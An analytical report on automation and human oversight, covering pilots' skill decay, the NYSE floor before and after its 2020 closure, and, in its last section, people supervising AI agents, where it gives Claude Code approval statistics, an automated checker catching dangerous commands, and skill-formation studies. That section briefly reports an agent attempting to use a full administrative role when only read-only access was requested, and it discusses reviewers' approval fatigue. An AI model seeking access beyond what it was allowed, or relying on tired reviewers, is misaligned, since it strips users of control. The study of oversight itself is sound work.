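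The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings, and pilots evidently found it easier to notice a problem than to work out what to do about it. When the altimeter gave a false reading, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

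About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent when they flew fully by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This fits Bainbridge's argument about attention, but it is only a correlation among 16 volunteers. The researchers had no scores from before these pilots began using automation, so they inferred the loss of skill from which skills were strong and which were weak.

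Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had an airline schedule almost all of their 57 pilots for the test at random, so that confident pilots could not select themselves. The autopilot failed during the approach and the pilots had to land by hand:

| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
|---|---|---|
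| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average total flying time | 15,020 hours | 3,374 hours |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond licensing limits | 25.9% | 6.7% |

The captains had more than four times the experience but did worse. Lack of recent practice is a plausible reason, but the captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016) separated some of these factors by comparing captains and first officers on long-haul and short-haul routes, 126 pilots in all. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. The type of aircraft may still explain part of the difference, but together these studies are good evidence that experience does not replace practice.

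People are also poor judges of their own skill. The Flight Safety Foundation described a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled. On average, they flew all five basic manoeuvres in the test below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

Pilots lack practice partly because of airline policy. In a 2019 industry survey reported in AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, only 36 percent of respondents said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions.

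Training does not always help either. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. NASA slides suggest this is because airlines train pilots on only one example of each kind of emergency, so pilots may never acquire a general skill that they could later lose. The London Metal Exchange's night staff had a similar gap in their training, which covered faulty orders but not a dangerous price rise caused by genuine ones.

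### How work on the trading floor changed

The closest evidence for exchanges comes from *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of the New York Stock Exchange floor between 2003 and 2012 based on observation and interviews, including 29 visits from 2008 to 2010.

In 2003 researchers watched a specialist they call Ryan. A broker came to Ryan's post and described a large buy order before handing it over. Ryan answered that there were already many buyers, which suggested that the broker should come back later. People on the floor called this "giving looks". The specialist revealed enough about the waiting orders to help a trade happen, but not enough to harm the customers who had placed them. To do it well, a specialist had to know whom to trust, and Ryan and this broker had worked together 15 years earlier.

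In 2009 Beunza and Millo spent an hour at the post of a designated market maker (DMM), who was watching six screens. No broker came by. Before automation, the DMM had sensed from the run of buying and selling when a price was about to turn. Now an algorithm bought whenever a stock moved more than three dollars from its average price. The DMM understood the algorithm because it imitated a judgement the DMM had once made by instinct. Someone who started the job that year would have learned the rule without ever having made that judgement.

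Futures traders also relied on signals that electronic trading removed. Beunza and Millo cite the ethnographer Caitlin Zaloom, who found that traders reacted differently to an order depending on whether the voice calling it out sounded fearful or confident. Handheld devices removed these cues, which made it harder for traders to interpret what was happening even though their ability to read voices had not declined.

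The opening and closing auctions gave DMMs some regular practice. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Beunza and Millo compare it to an army training in peacetime, but they doubt that such brief practice is enough to train future brokers and specialists. The problem has become more serious since 2020, because DMMs now run far fewer auctions by hand.

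The flash crash of May 6, 2010, offers some evidence that people on the floor still had good judgement. Traders told Beunza and Millo they had recognised that no economic news could explain the fall and that the prices on other exchanges were "not real". One said that Procter & Gamble had dropped six dollars elsewhere but only one dollar on the NYSE. The traders had an interest in defending the floor, and the exchange's price limits had already slowed trading for them. In any case, many had learned the job before automatic execution became normal in 2006 and 2007, so they belonged to the generation whose skills Bainbridge expected to last.

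### Fading skills, obsolete skills and departing people

A trading floor can lose expertise even if nobody on it becomes less skilled, because some skills stop being useful. Once computers matched orders and anyone could see the order book, specialists no longer needed to remember which broker had been asking about a stock. Losing such a skill matters only if someone may need it again, for example when the electronic system fails.

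Skilled people also left. WatersTechnology's *'Hybrid Market' Spurs Specialists' Layoffs* reported that analysts considered layoffs at specialist firms inevitable. Beunza and Millo found that the firms dismissed many clerks and specialists, and that one firm gave back its licence because it thought nobody would buy the licence. According to the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, the number of floor traders fell from about 5,000 in the early 2000s to fewer than 1,000.

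The average skill of those who remained may have risen if firms kept their best people, or fallen if the best left for electronic trading firms that paid more. Either way, the exchange had fewer people to call on when many stocks needed attention at once.

Losing the clerks probably did more harm in the long run, because specialists had usually started as clerks. Once computers took over the routine orders, the exchange no longer had a way to produce new specialists.

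Trading statistics don't reliably show how much practice people were getting. Designated market makers' share of trading more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, to 13 percent, but they did most of this trading through algorithms.

None of this research measured floor supervisors' skill over time. Beunza and Millo described how the work changed but did not test anyone, and studies of the exchange's prices measured the whole market, which depends on much more than the people on the floor. Deskilling among DMMs is therefore a reasonable but unproven inference from Bainbridge's argument and the studies of pilots.

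The exchange could use simulations, like those used for pilots, to test whether DMMs' skill has faded. It could show DMMs the orders from difficult past openings, without the outcome, and compare the prices they choose with where each stock soon traded. This would be fairer than comparing auctions they ran by hand before and after 2020, which would not settle the question because the ones they still run tend to be harder. If the exchange repeated the test every year, falling scores among the same people would indicate fading skill, while low scores among newcomers alone would suggest that they had never learned it.

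## Whether people on the floor still added value, and why they were kept

Nobody has tested whether people on the New York Stock Exchange floor lost skill, but researchers have measured what happened to the market when they left. On March 23, 2020, the exchange closed its floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, and electronic trading continued. Earlier closures, after the September 11 attacks and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading on the exchange, so researchers had never been able to observe it operating without its floor.

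### How the closure worked as a test

The Congressional Research Service reports that designated market makers (DMMs) kept trading remotely during the closure, while floor brokers could not trade at all. Michael Blaugrund, the exchange's chief operating officer, said in Markets Media that DMMs still had to quote prices and answered to the listed companies. But if an algorithm could not open a stock, no human DMM would step in.

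The pandemic was moving every stock at the time, so researchers used Nasdaq stocks as a control, as Hendershott and Moulton had for the Hybrid Market. The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average spread on NYSE stocks rises from 10 cents to 16, while the spread on similar Nasdaq stocks rises from 10 cents to 15. The estimated effect of the closure is the difference between the two changes:

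(16 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 1 cent

This comparison is valid only if NYSE stocks would have changed as much as Nasdaq stocks did if the floor had stayed open. That may not be true for 2020, because Nasdaq lists more technology companies, which the pandemic disrupted less than it did many NYSE companies. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching similar stocks. They can also check whether the effect disappears when the floor reopens, since there is no reason to expect a difference between industries to end on that date.

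The NYSE reopened its floor in stages in 2020. On May 26 about 80 floor brokers returned, a quarter of the total, but no designated market makers (DMMs) did, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. On June 17 some DMMs returned and could again run auctions by hand. They could not accept spoken bids and offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020).

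### Wider spreads without the floor

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew, relative to Nasdaq stocks, when the floor closed. A pricing error is roughly the gap between a price and the level the available information supports. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches, reports that pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent. Spreads rose by 11 percent as a proportion of the share price, according to Rearick's *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*.

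On a stock with a ten-cent spread, 11 percent is about one cent. Someone who bought and then sold 100 shares would lose an extra $1.10, and a fund doing the same with a million shares would lose an extra $11,000. Roesch told Rearick that the cost falls mainly on people who trade often or in large amounts.

The effect was strongest in and around the opening and closing auctions, according to the 2020 version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. *Is 24/7 Trading Better?* (Blonien and Ober, 2025) similarly reports that the published version found most of the benefit at the open, at the close and early in the day. Brogaard and colleagues suggested in 2020 that trading is least routine at these times, so an algorithm has the most trouble replacing a person.

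They used the two partial reopenings to look for the reason, and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Traders call some of this information "colour", a sense of how easily a trade can be done that they pick up from what others are saying and doing. Roesch gave the university another reason, that clients can leave a broker some latitude in handling an order.

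The exchange brought back brokers and DMMs on different dates, which helps separate the effects of the two groups but doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. When brokers returned on May 26, they regained their special closing orders as well as the chance to talk to each other, and only a quarter of them were on the floor. When DMMs returned three weeks later, they also regained the ability to run auctions by hand. The conclusion about face-to-face information is therefore plausible, but less certain than the finding that spreads widened.

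### Better information before the close

Hu and Murphy's *Vestigial Tails?* (2020) studied the closing auction and took a much less favourable view of the floor. It focused mainly on the Closing D Order, which only floor brokers can send. In the years studied, most customers had to send their closing orders by 3:50 p.m. and could not cancel them after that, but a floor broker could enter, change or cancel a D Order until ten seconds before 4:00. Until 3:55, the exchange left D Orders out of the auction figures it published.

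In S&P 500 stocks between 2011 and 2018, the expected closing price in those figures just before 3:55 was more than 1.05 percent away from the final price on the NYSE, compared with about 0.1 percent on Nasdaq. When the NYSE added the D Orders at 3:55, the imbalance switched from excess buying to excess selling, or the reverse, in about one auction in six.

The NYSE's final closing prices were also slightly worse. Hu and Murphy measured how far the auction moved the price and how much of that movement reversed by the next morning's opening. If a price jumps three cents at the close and falls back two cents overnight, most of the jump probably came from a shortage of sellers rather than news. About two-thirds of the movement reversed on the NYSE, compared with about one-third on Nasdaq.

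When the floor closed, brokers could not send D Orders, and most customers seem to have switched to ordinary orders. The exchange's own figures, which Hu and Murphy cite, have D Orders falling from about 30 percent of closing volume to zero, while ordinary market orders for the close rose from 50 to 70 percent. As a result, the volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56 percent of the final amount to 84 percent, then dropped back to 55 percent when brokers returned. Their estimates of the changes, relative to Nasdaq, were these:

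| NYSE closing auctions | After the floor closed | After brokers returned |
|---|---|---|
| Matched volume at 3:55, as a share of the final volume | Up 28 points | Down 29 points |
| Gap between the expected price at 3:55 and the final price | Down 124 basis points | Up 104 basis points |
| Imbalance at 3:55, relative to matched volume | Down 6 points | Up 17 points |
| Gap between the last sale and the closing price | Up 4.0 basis points | Down 1.9 basis points |

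(The draft's introduction gives a smaller fall in the expected-price gap, 106 basis points.) The first three rows are strong evidence because the changes appeared when the floor closed and disappeared when the brokers returned. But they concern what the public knew five minutes before the auction, not the price at which people traded.

The last row favors the floor, since closing prices moved further from the last sale without it. Hu and Murphy doubted that the closure was responsible, because less than half of this change went away afterwards. They also found no significant change in overnight reversals. The 2020 draft therefore shows clearly that closing the floor improved the public's information, but gives no clear sign that it improved the closing price.

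Unlike the draft, the published version of *Vestigial Tails?* is mainly about the overnight reversals. It attributes the NYSE's stronger reversals to unusually large imbalances in the last minutes, especially in stocks where high floor-broker fees may discourage competition in the auction. It also treats the 2020 closure as evidence that the auction's design causes the problem, which is a stronger claim about final prices than the draft made.

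### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies partly disagree about the closing auction. Brogaard and colleagues found that some of the largest benefits of having people on the floor came around that auction, so it isn't quite right to say that people helped during the day and did harm at the close.

The studies disagree largely because they measured different things. A customer who trades at 3:40 cares about the spread then, while an index fund that has to trade at the closing price cares about the auction. The floor could have narrowed the customer's spread and still given the fund a price that reversed overnight. Even the 4-basis-point increase in Hu and Murphy's own table would fit the argument that auctions went less smoothly without people, although they prefer another explanation.

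They also measured the removal of different things. Public information improved because of the loss of D Orders, which arrived late and stayed hidden until 3:55. The exchange could have changed the rules on late entry and disclosure without removing anyone from the floor. In 2024 it did change the disclosure rule, and began including D Orders in its public figures from 3:50. Hu and Murphy had suggested a change of this kind as a milder alternative to abolishing D Orders.

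*Closing auctions* (Jegadeesh and Wu, 2022) found that the NYSE's close offers more depth than Nasdaq's, so it can absorb a larger order for the same movement in price. This suggests that the NYSE's close has advantages that neither the expected price nor the overnight reversal would capture. But the study compares two exchanges, and doesn't show how much of the depth came from people.

There seems to be a fairly good case that the floor helped ordinary trading near the open and close, but a weak case for the secrecy around its closing orders. The evidence on whether the floor improved closing prices is mixed.

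### What each exchange reported

The NYSE and Nasdaq both published analyses and had an obvious interest in the result. The NYSE advertises its floor to companies choosing where to list, while Nasdaq tells them a floor is unnecessary.

NYSE researchers compared the month before the floor closed with the first three and a half weeks after. The Congressional Research Service reports that spreads widened and that far fewer shares were on offer in the last half-hour of trading. The wider spreads are slightly stronger evidence that the floor added value than they first appear, because share prices were collapsing before the closure and recovering after it, so spreads might have been expected to narrow.

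The exchange's other figures are weaker evidence. NYSE reported that on the day the brokers returned, its opening prices were 5 percent closer to later trading than in the week before, while Nasdaq's were 1 percent further away, but one day is too short to mean much. In June, NYSE (2020) reported that closing prices were often more accurate in auctions where floor brokers did more of the trading. But brokers and their clients choose which auctions to take part in, and they may avoid those that look likely to go badly.

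The figures most relevant to human judgement come from early 2021. Designated market makers (DMMs) had to work remotely again from December 28, 2020 to January 22, 2021, so they could not run auctions by hand. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reports that when they came back, prices in the auctions that follow a trading pause were closer to where the stock traded over the next two minutes. A person ought to be most useful in this kind of auction.

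However, the exchange measured the gap as a percentage of each stock's price range for the day, and the market was more volatile when the DMMs returned, so the measure would have improved even if they had made no difference. A reopening price that is 20 cents off is off by 10 percent of the range if the stock moves between $20 and $22 that day, but by only 5 percent if it moves between $20 and $24.

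Nasdaq's case came from its chief economist. Mackintosh (2020), in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, argued that Nasdaq stocks had narrower spreads and steadier auction prices throughout March 2020, and that a human trader with special advantages "seems to make things worse for everyone else". Most of this evidence compares the two exchanges' levels, which also depend on the companies they list. The changes after March 23 are more informative, and they don't all help Nasdaq:

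| S&P 500 stocks, March 2020 | NYSE floor open | NYSE floor closed |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads around the open | 48% lower on Nasdaq | 38% lower on Nasdaq |
| Spreads before the close | 13% lower on Nasdaq | 25% lower on Nasdaq |
| Time the NYSE had the best price in its own stocks | 36% | 28% |

By these figures, when the floor closed, NYSE spreads fell by about 16 percent relative to Nasdaq's around the open and rose by about 16 percent before the close. The rise before the close is evidence that the floor added value, and it is notable because the figures come from Nasdaq, a competitor of NYSE. The fall around the open contradicts Brogaard and colleagues, who found that floor traders mattered a great deal at the open. Where the two sources differ, the academic study is the better guide, because Mackintosh's data after the closure cover little more than a week and only large companies.

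### The outages of July 2015

An earlier accident removed the DMMs' algorithms too. On July 8, 2015, a technical fault stopped all trading on the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m., and people traded its stocks on other exchanges. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) found that the average spread on NYSE-listed stocks rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points in the 19 minutes around the stoppage, while spreads on Nasdaq stocks hardly changed. The cost of buying and then selling $10,000 of NYSE-listed shares rose from about $18 to $27.

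Spreads rose most for small companies, by 51 percent for the smallest 30 percent of NYSE stocks compared with 33 percent for the largest 30 percent. The SEC also found that in the least-traded stocks, the NYSE had been the only exchange offering the best price for 10 to 25 percent of the day. When the NYSE stopped trading, other exchanges offered plenty of shares in small companies but at worse prices.

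The SEC's figures don't distinguish DMMs from everyone else who traded on the NYSE. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) isolates the DMMs' effect by comparing the NYSE's breakdown with one at another American exchange the same week, where the traders who provided prices had no duty to do so. Losing those traders left trading conditions unchanged, presumably because others took their place, but losing the DMMs made conditions worse across the whole market.

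The comparison is good evidence that DMM firms contributed something that competitors did not immediately replace, although it relies on two accidents and the exchanges differ in more than their DMMs. Clark-Joseph and colleagues found this contribution striking because the firms' formal obligations were only mild.

The outage is not evidence that the people on the floor mattered, because it switched off the algorithms that designated market makers (DMMs) use to maintain their quotes. Hu and Murphy point out that the exchange's rules require DMMs to use these algorithms, and that the vast majority of DMMs' activity is electronic trading for their own accounts.

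### A veto, a conversation and a duty to quote

These studies can easily run together three reasons why a floor might improve a market. A person may use a veto, for example by refusing to open a stock at the price an algorithm proposes. People may tell each other things that never reach a screen. Or a firm may have a duty to quote prices, which an algorithm can carry out. The events of 2015 and 2020 affected these in different combinations:

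| Event | DMM firms' quotes | Face-to-face contact | Auctions run by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE outage, July 2015 | Stop on the NYSE | Of little use while trading is stopped | Impossible during the outage |
| Floor closes, March 2020 | Continue | Stops | Stop |
| Some brokers return, May 2020 | Continue | Partly returns | Still impossible |
| Some DMMs return, June 2020 | Continue | Increases, but no spoken bids to DMMs | Return for some stocks |

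DMM firms kept their duty to quote throughout 2020, so losing that duty can't explain why spreads widened. Having people on the floor probably mattered, although a remote DMM may also have adjusted the firm's algorithm less well.

The duty can also matter by itself. *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (2018) uses a threshold in the NYSE's terms for DMMs, which become more demanding and more rewarding when a stock trades fewer than one million shares a day. It compares months just below the threshold with months just above it, which isolates the effect of the terms because nothing else about the company changes there. Below the threshold, more shares were available and spreads were narrower, without any person having to do anything differently. The study can't separate the effect of the duties from that of the rewards, since both increase at the same point.

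There is much less evidence about the veto. None of the academic results isolates cases in which a DMM saw an algorithm's price and chose another. The exchange's figures from early 2021 come closest, but their measure is unreliable. So the finding that floor traders improved the market does not show that they did so by supervising the machines. If Brogaard and colleagues are right about the mechanism, people were valuable mostly for the information they provided rather than for checking a computer's decisions.

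The distinction has become clearer at the close. Lichoulas (2025), a data scientist at the NYSE, reports that since August 29, 2025, all floor brokers have entered D Orders through automated software from outside companies. As brokers moved to this software, the share of D Orders arriving in the last ten seconds before the cutoff rose from 4.45 to 13.4 percent. Clients still need a floor broker to use a D Order, but much of what they pay for is a later deadline.

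### Why the exchange kept the roles

A slight improvement to the market may not justify the cost of running a floor, but the exchange had other reasons to keep it, and fees were probably the most important. When Hu and Murphy wrote, the exchange charged $40 to $110 to trade 100,000 shares in a closing auction with ordinary orders. The same trade could cost $80 to $250 with a D Order that the broker had entered or changed in the last 25 minutes of trading.

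The NYSE reportedly earned $149 million from auction fees in 2018, more than half of its trading revenue. Hu and Murphy estimate that $52 million to $101 million of that came from D Orders. The lower figure is 35 percent of the auction fees, matching D Orders' share of closing volume, and the higher one presumably allows for their higher fees.

The exchange would not have lost all of this revenue by abolishing D Orders, although Hu and Murphy call it additional. During the closure, most of those customers sent ordinary orders instead, which also carry a fee. The exchange therefore gains the difference between the two fees, plus the fees on any trading that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That is still a good reason to keep D Orders, and their use has grown. Bazinas (2023), in *The shifting dynamics of the NYSE Closing Auction*, reports that they rose from 34.5 percent of the volume traded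 in closing auctions at the start of 2021 to 42.7 percent in the third quarter of 2023.

Customers pay because the late deadline is useful to them. A fund that wants to buy at the close can wait to see whether there are enough sellers, and cancel if the price moves against it. Some funds also like to hide their plans from high-frequency traders. Hu and Murphy accept that these customers benefit, but argue that the late deadline harms everyone else who relies on the closing price.

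Brokers also had better information. At the time of the study, they received figures on the coming auction from 2:00 p.m., while the public had to wait until 3:45. An advantage like this gives brokers a reason to stay on the floor and clients a reason to hire them, whether or not the brokers' judgement is good.

The arrangement for DMMs is more of a bargain, in which they receive privileges in return for duties. Hu and Murphy suggest that brokers' advantages at the close might partly subsidise firms that also work as DMMs and have to quote narrow spreads all day. If so, abolishing D Orders could make daytime trading more expensive. This explanation would reconcile their results with those of Brogaard and colleagues, but it applies only to firms that do both jobs, and Hu and Murphy describe the two businesses as distinct.

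The floor also helps the exchange win listings. The NYSE told companies that its mix of people and machines offered "unmatched stability", particularly in turbulent markets. Listings are valuable partly because nearly all closing orders for a stock go to the exchange that lists it, so each company that chooses the NYSE for its floor brings it auction fees. Hu and Murphy found little support for the claim about stability, at least at the close. On days when many options and futures expired together, extra closing orders made the NYSE's expected prices much less accurate but hardly affected Nasdaq's.

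Accountability is a better argument for the DMM than for the floor. Nasdaq encourages many market makers to compete in each stock, which may well produce better prices but leaves no single firm responsible if trading goes badly. On the NYSE, a company knows which firm is responsible for its stock. Blaugrund said in March 2020 that this responsibility continued after everyone had left the floor, so an exchange could have it without a floor.

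None of these reasons for keeping people on the floor depends on a person overruling a machine. The roles could have lasted just as long with a worthless veto, so their survival is poor evidence that the veto mattered.

### Closed futures pits and surviving options floors

CME, the Chicago futures exchange, closed most of its futures pits in 2015, and about a tenth of its business was still done on trading floors when the pandemic began. In 2021 it decided not to reopen most of the pits it had shut in 2020, but it kept the pit for options on short-term interest rates.

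Options floors have lasted better. In 2020 the NYSE planned to reopen its options floor in San Francisco before the one in New York, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Eyes 'Safe' NY Floor Reopening*. Cboe, the largest American options exchange, wanted to reopen its Chicago floor because customers could not complete some of their riskiest and most complex orders electronically, as Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports. Cboe moved to a new floor in 2022.

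Differences between the products probably explain much of this. A popular futures contract is one standard item with thousands of orders waiting, and a computer can match them easily. An options order may combine several contracts, for example buying one that pays if a stock rises above $50 and selling another that pays if it rises above $60. If nobody is waiting to take the other side of that exact combination, a broker has to find traders and negotiate a price. This fits the idea that people are most useful for work that isn't routine.

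The floor's advantage in complex orders may not last. Cboe's chief executive said in 2020 that the exchange would soon have electronic tools to replicate it, and analysts asked why the exchange was reopening the floor at all.

Most of the evidence comes from floors that survived, which can make people on the floor seem more useful than they were across all exchanges. Suppose ten exchanges automate, and people still add value at only three of them. If the other seven close their floors, researchers who later study the remaining three will find that people add value at every one. Nobody could run the 2020 test on an exchange that had closed its floor years earlier.

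The bias can also work in the other direction, because an exchange may close a useful floor when it pays all the costs but shares the benefits with the whole market. The study of DMMs' terms found that most of the improvement in prices took place on markets other than the NYSE, so an exchange that looked only at its own trading would have underestimated what its DMMs were doing. A floor may also survive on fees and advertising even if its people do nothing for prices.

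Comparing a floor with an exchange that had already automated helps somewhat. *Automated Versus Floor Trading* (Venkataraman, 2001) compared similar companies on the automated Paris exchange and the NYSE floor in the late 1990s, and found that trading cost 14 basis points more in Paris after adjusting for several differences between the two. But Paris and New York differed in more than their use of people, and the NYSE specialists still handled nearly every trade. A fairer test would follow many exchanges from before they automated, including those that later closed their floors, and compare what happened to prices when the people left.

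## People who oversee AI systems today

The New York Stock Exchange took about thirty years to go from machines that carried orders to machines that executed nearly all of them. People who supervise AI agents, systems that take actions such as running commands on a computer, have gone through a similar change in a year or two. Like exchange specialists, they have real authority only if they can make binding decisions, have enough time and information, are competent, and are free to refuse. But their powers vary. Some can only see what a system does, some can speak about it in public, and some can stop it.

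### Users who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Its default setting used to require the user to approve each action, so users had the power to stop it. They also seemed to meet most of the conditions for using that power well. A refusal was binding and delayed them only a little, and they knew better than anyone what they had asked for.

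Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which is more telling. A plan describes the whole task, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission request concerns a single command, and a developer may have to answer hundreds in a day. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since users often reject a plan just because they want something different, but they do suggest that users pay attention when they are asked something they can answer.

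By June 2026, about half of the users who ran the program from a command line had also written rules that approved certain commands in advance, so the program would not ask about them. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off completely.

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a practice environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones. The published figures imply these results:

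| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for auto mode. They disagreed in 806 cases, and the tester was right in 6 of them. The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, catching 5 percent of those compared with about 15 percent of the ones it blocked. Adding a tester's approval to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

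Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and the test has limits. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would have blocked harmless work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone who could lose a week's work. But that doesn't explain well why they refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests. The stakes were the same throughout, so they were probably getting used to saying yes, as traders at Citigroup had with their warning boxes.

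Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

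In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The exchange's liquidity replenishment points similarly called in a person once the automatic system reached a limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

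### Approval gives way to interruption

Users were moving away from approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

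Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and it would mean that people can stop approving individual actions without giving up control. But part of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have switched off permission requests have no other way to object. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

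Most interruptions probably aren't attempts to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, so these shares are approximate.

Interrupting an AI agent, like using a trading firm's stop switch, can't undo what has already happened. That matters less for software than for trading. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface, which other companies use to build them, were irreversible. But people have less opportunity to step in as the work gets harder, partly because a complex task has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one. On the same interface, people were involved in some way in 87 percent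 of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex.

### Whether users keep the skill to check

A user also has to understand what they are approving. Anthropic describes a case in which someone at the company asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A person reviewing the request would have needed to know what the role allowed to see a reason to refuse it.

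The colonoscopy studies tested whether experienced doctors lose such knowledge when they work with AI. Several studies from 2026 cover people still acquiring it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The assistant could produce complete, correct answers to both tasks.

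The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15 percent of the available marks, and didn't finish significantly faster. In an exploratory breakdown by type of question, the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find an error in code and explain it. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. A supervisor of AI-written code needs debugging skills more than most others.

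How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Screen recordings showed these patterns in the AI group:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
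| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who were more curious or able may have asked better questions. The trial also covered about an hour of learning, not months of supervising an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because the user has less to think about.

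Two larger or longer studies found similar results but provide weaker evidence of the cause. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI assistance available on request, then without help again. People requested more help when it was cheaper, and those who had requested it did worse in the last phase. However, struggling people have more reason to ask for help, so some of the difference may have been there already.

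*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to gain skill more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. A likely explanation for the exception is selection, since anyone who had let AI replace their practice would have struggled to qualify. If so, a test without AI can distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks equally good.

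There is not yet enough evidence to conclude that AI is eroding supervisors' skills on a large scale. So far, the evidence that AI makes experts worse is weaker than the evidence that it slows learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but are small, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only what those people produced. For example, Anthropic can see how often a user approves a command, but not whether the user could have written it.

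### Doctors who sign off on prescriptions

Professionals who approve AI decisions differ from users in that someone else bears most of the risk. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system chooses from a set of approved treatments. Hard limits restrict it to treatments applied to the skin and exclude severe acne, whether or not a doctor is paying attention.

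The doctors' role shrinks in stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) agree on the outline but not on every detail:

| Stage | What doctors do | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it (two doctors according to ABC News, one according to ASCO) | To stop |
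| Up to 500 patients | Review every case after the AI has issued the prescription | To see, and correct afterwards |
| After that | Review a sample (10 percent each month according to ABC News, a weekly sample according to ASCO) | To see some cases |

In the last stage, a doctor also reviews every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed on to a person. This matters because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the system issues 500 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a 10 percent sample has only about a 41 percent chance of including any of the five, and the doctor would still have to recognise the error.

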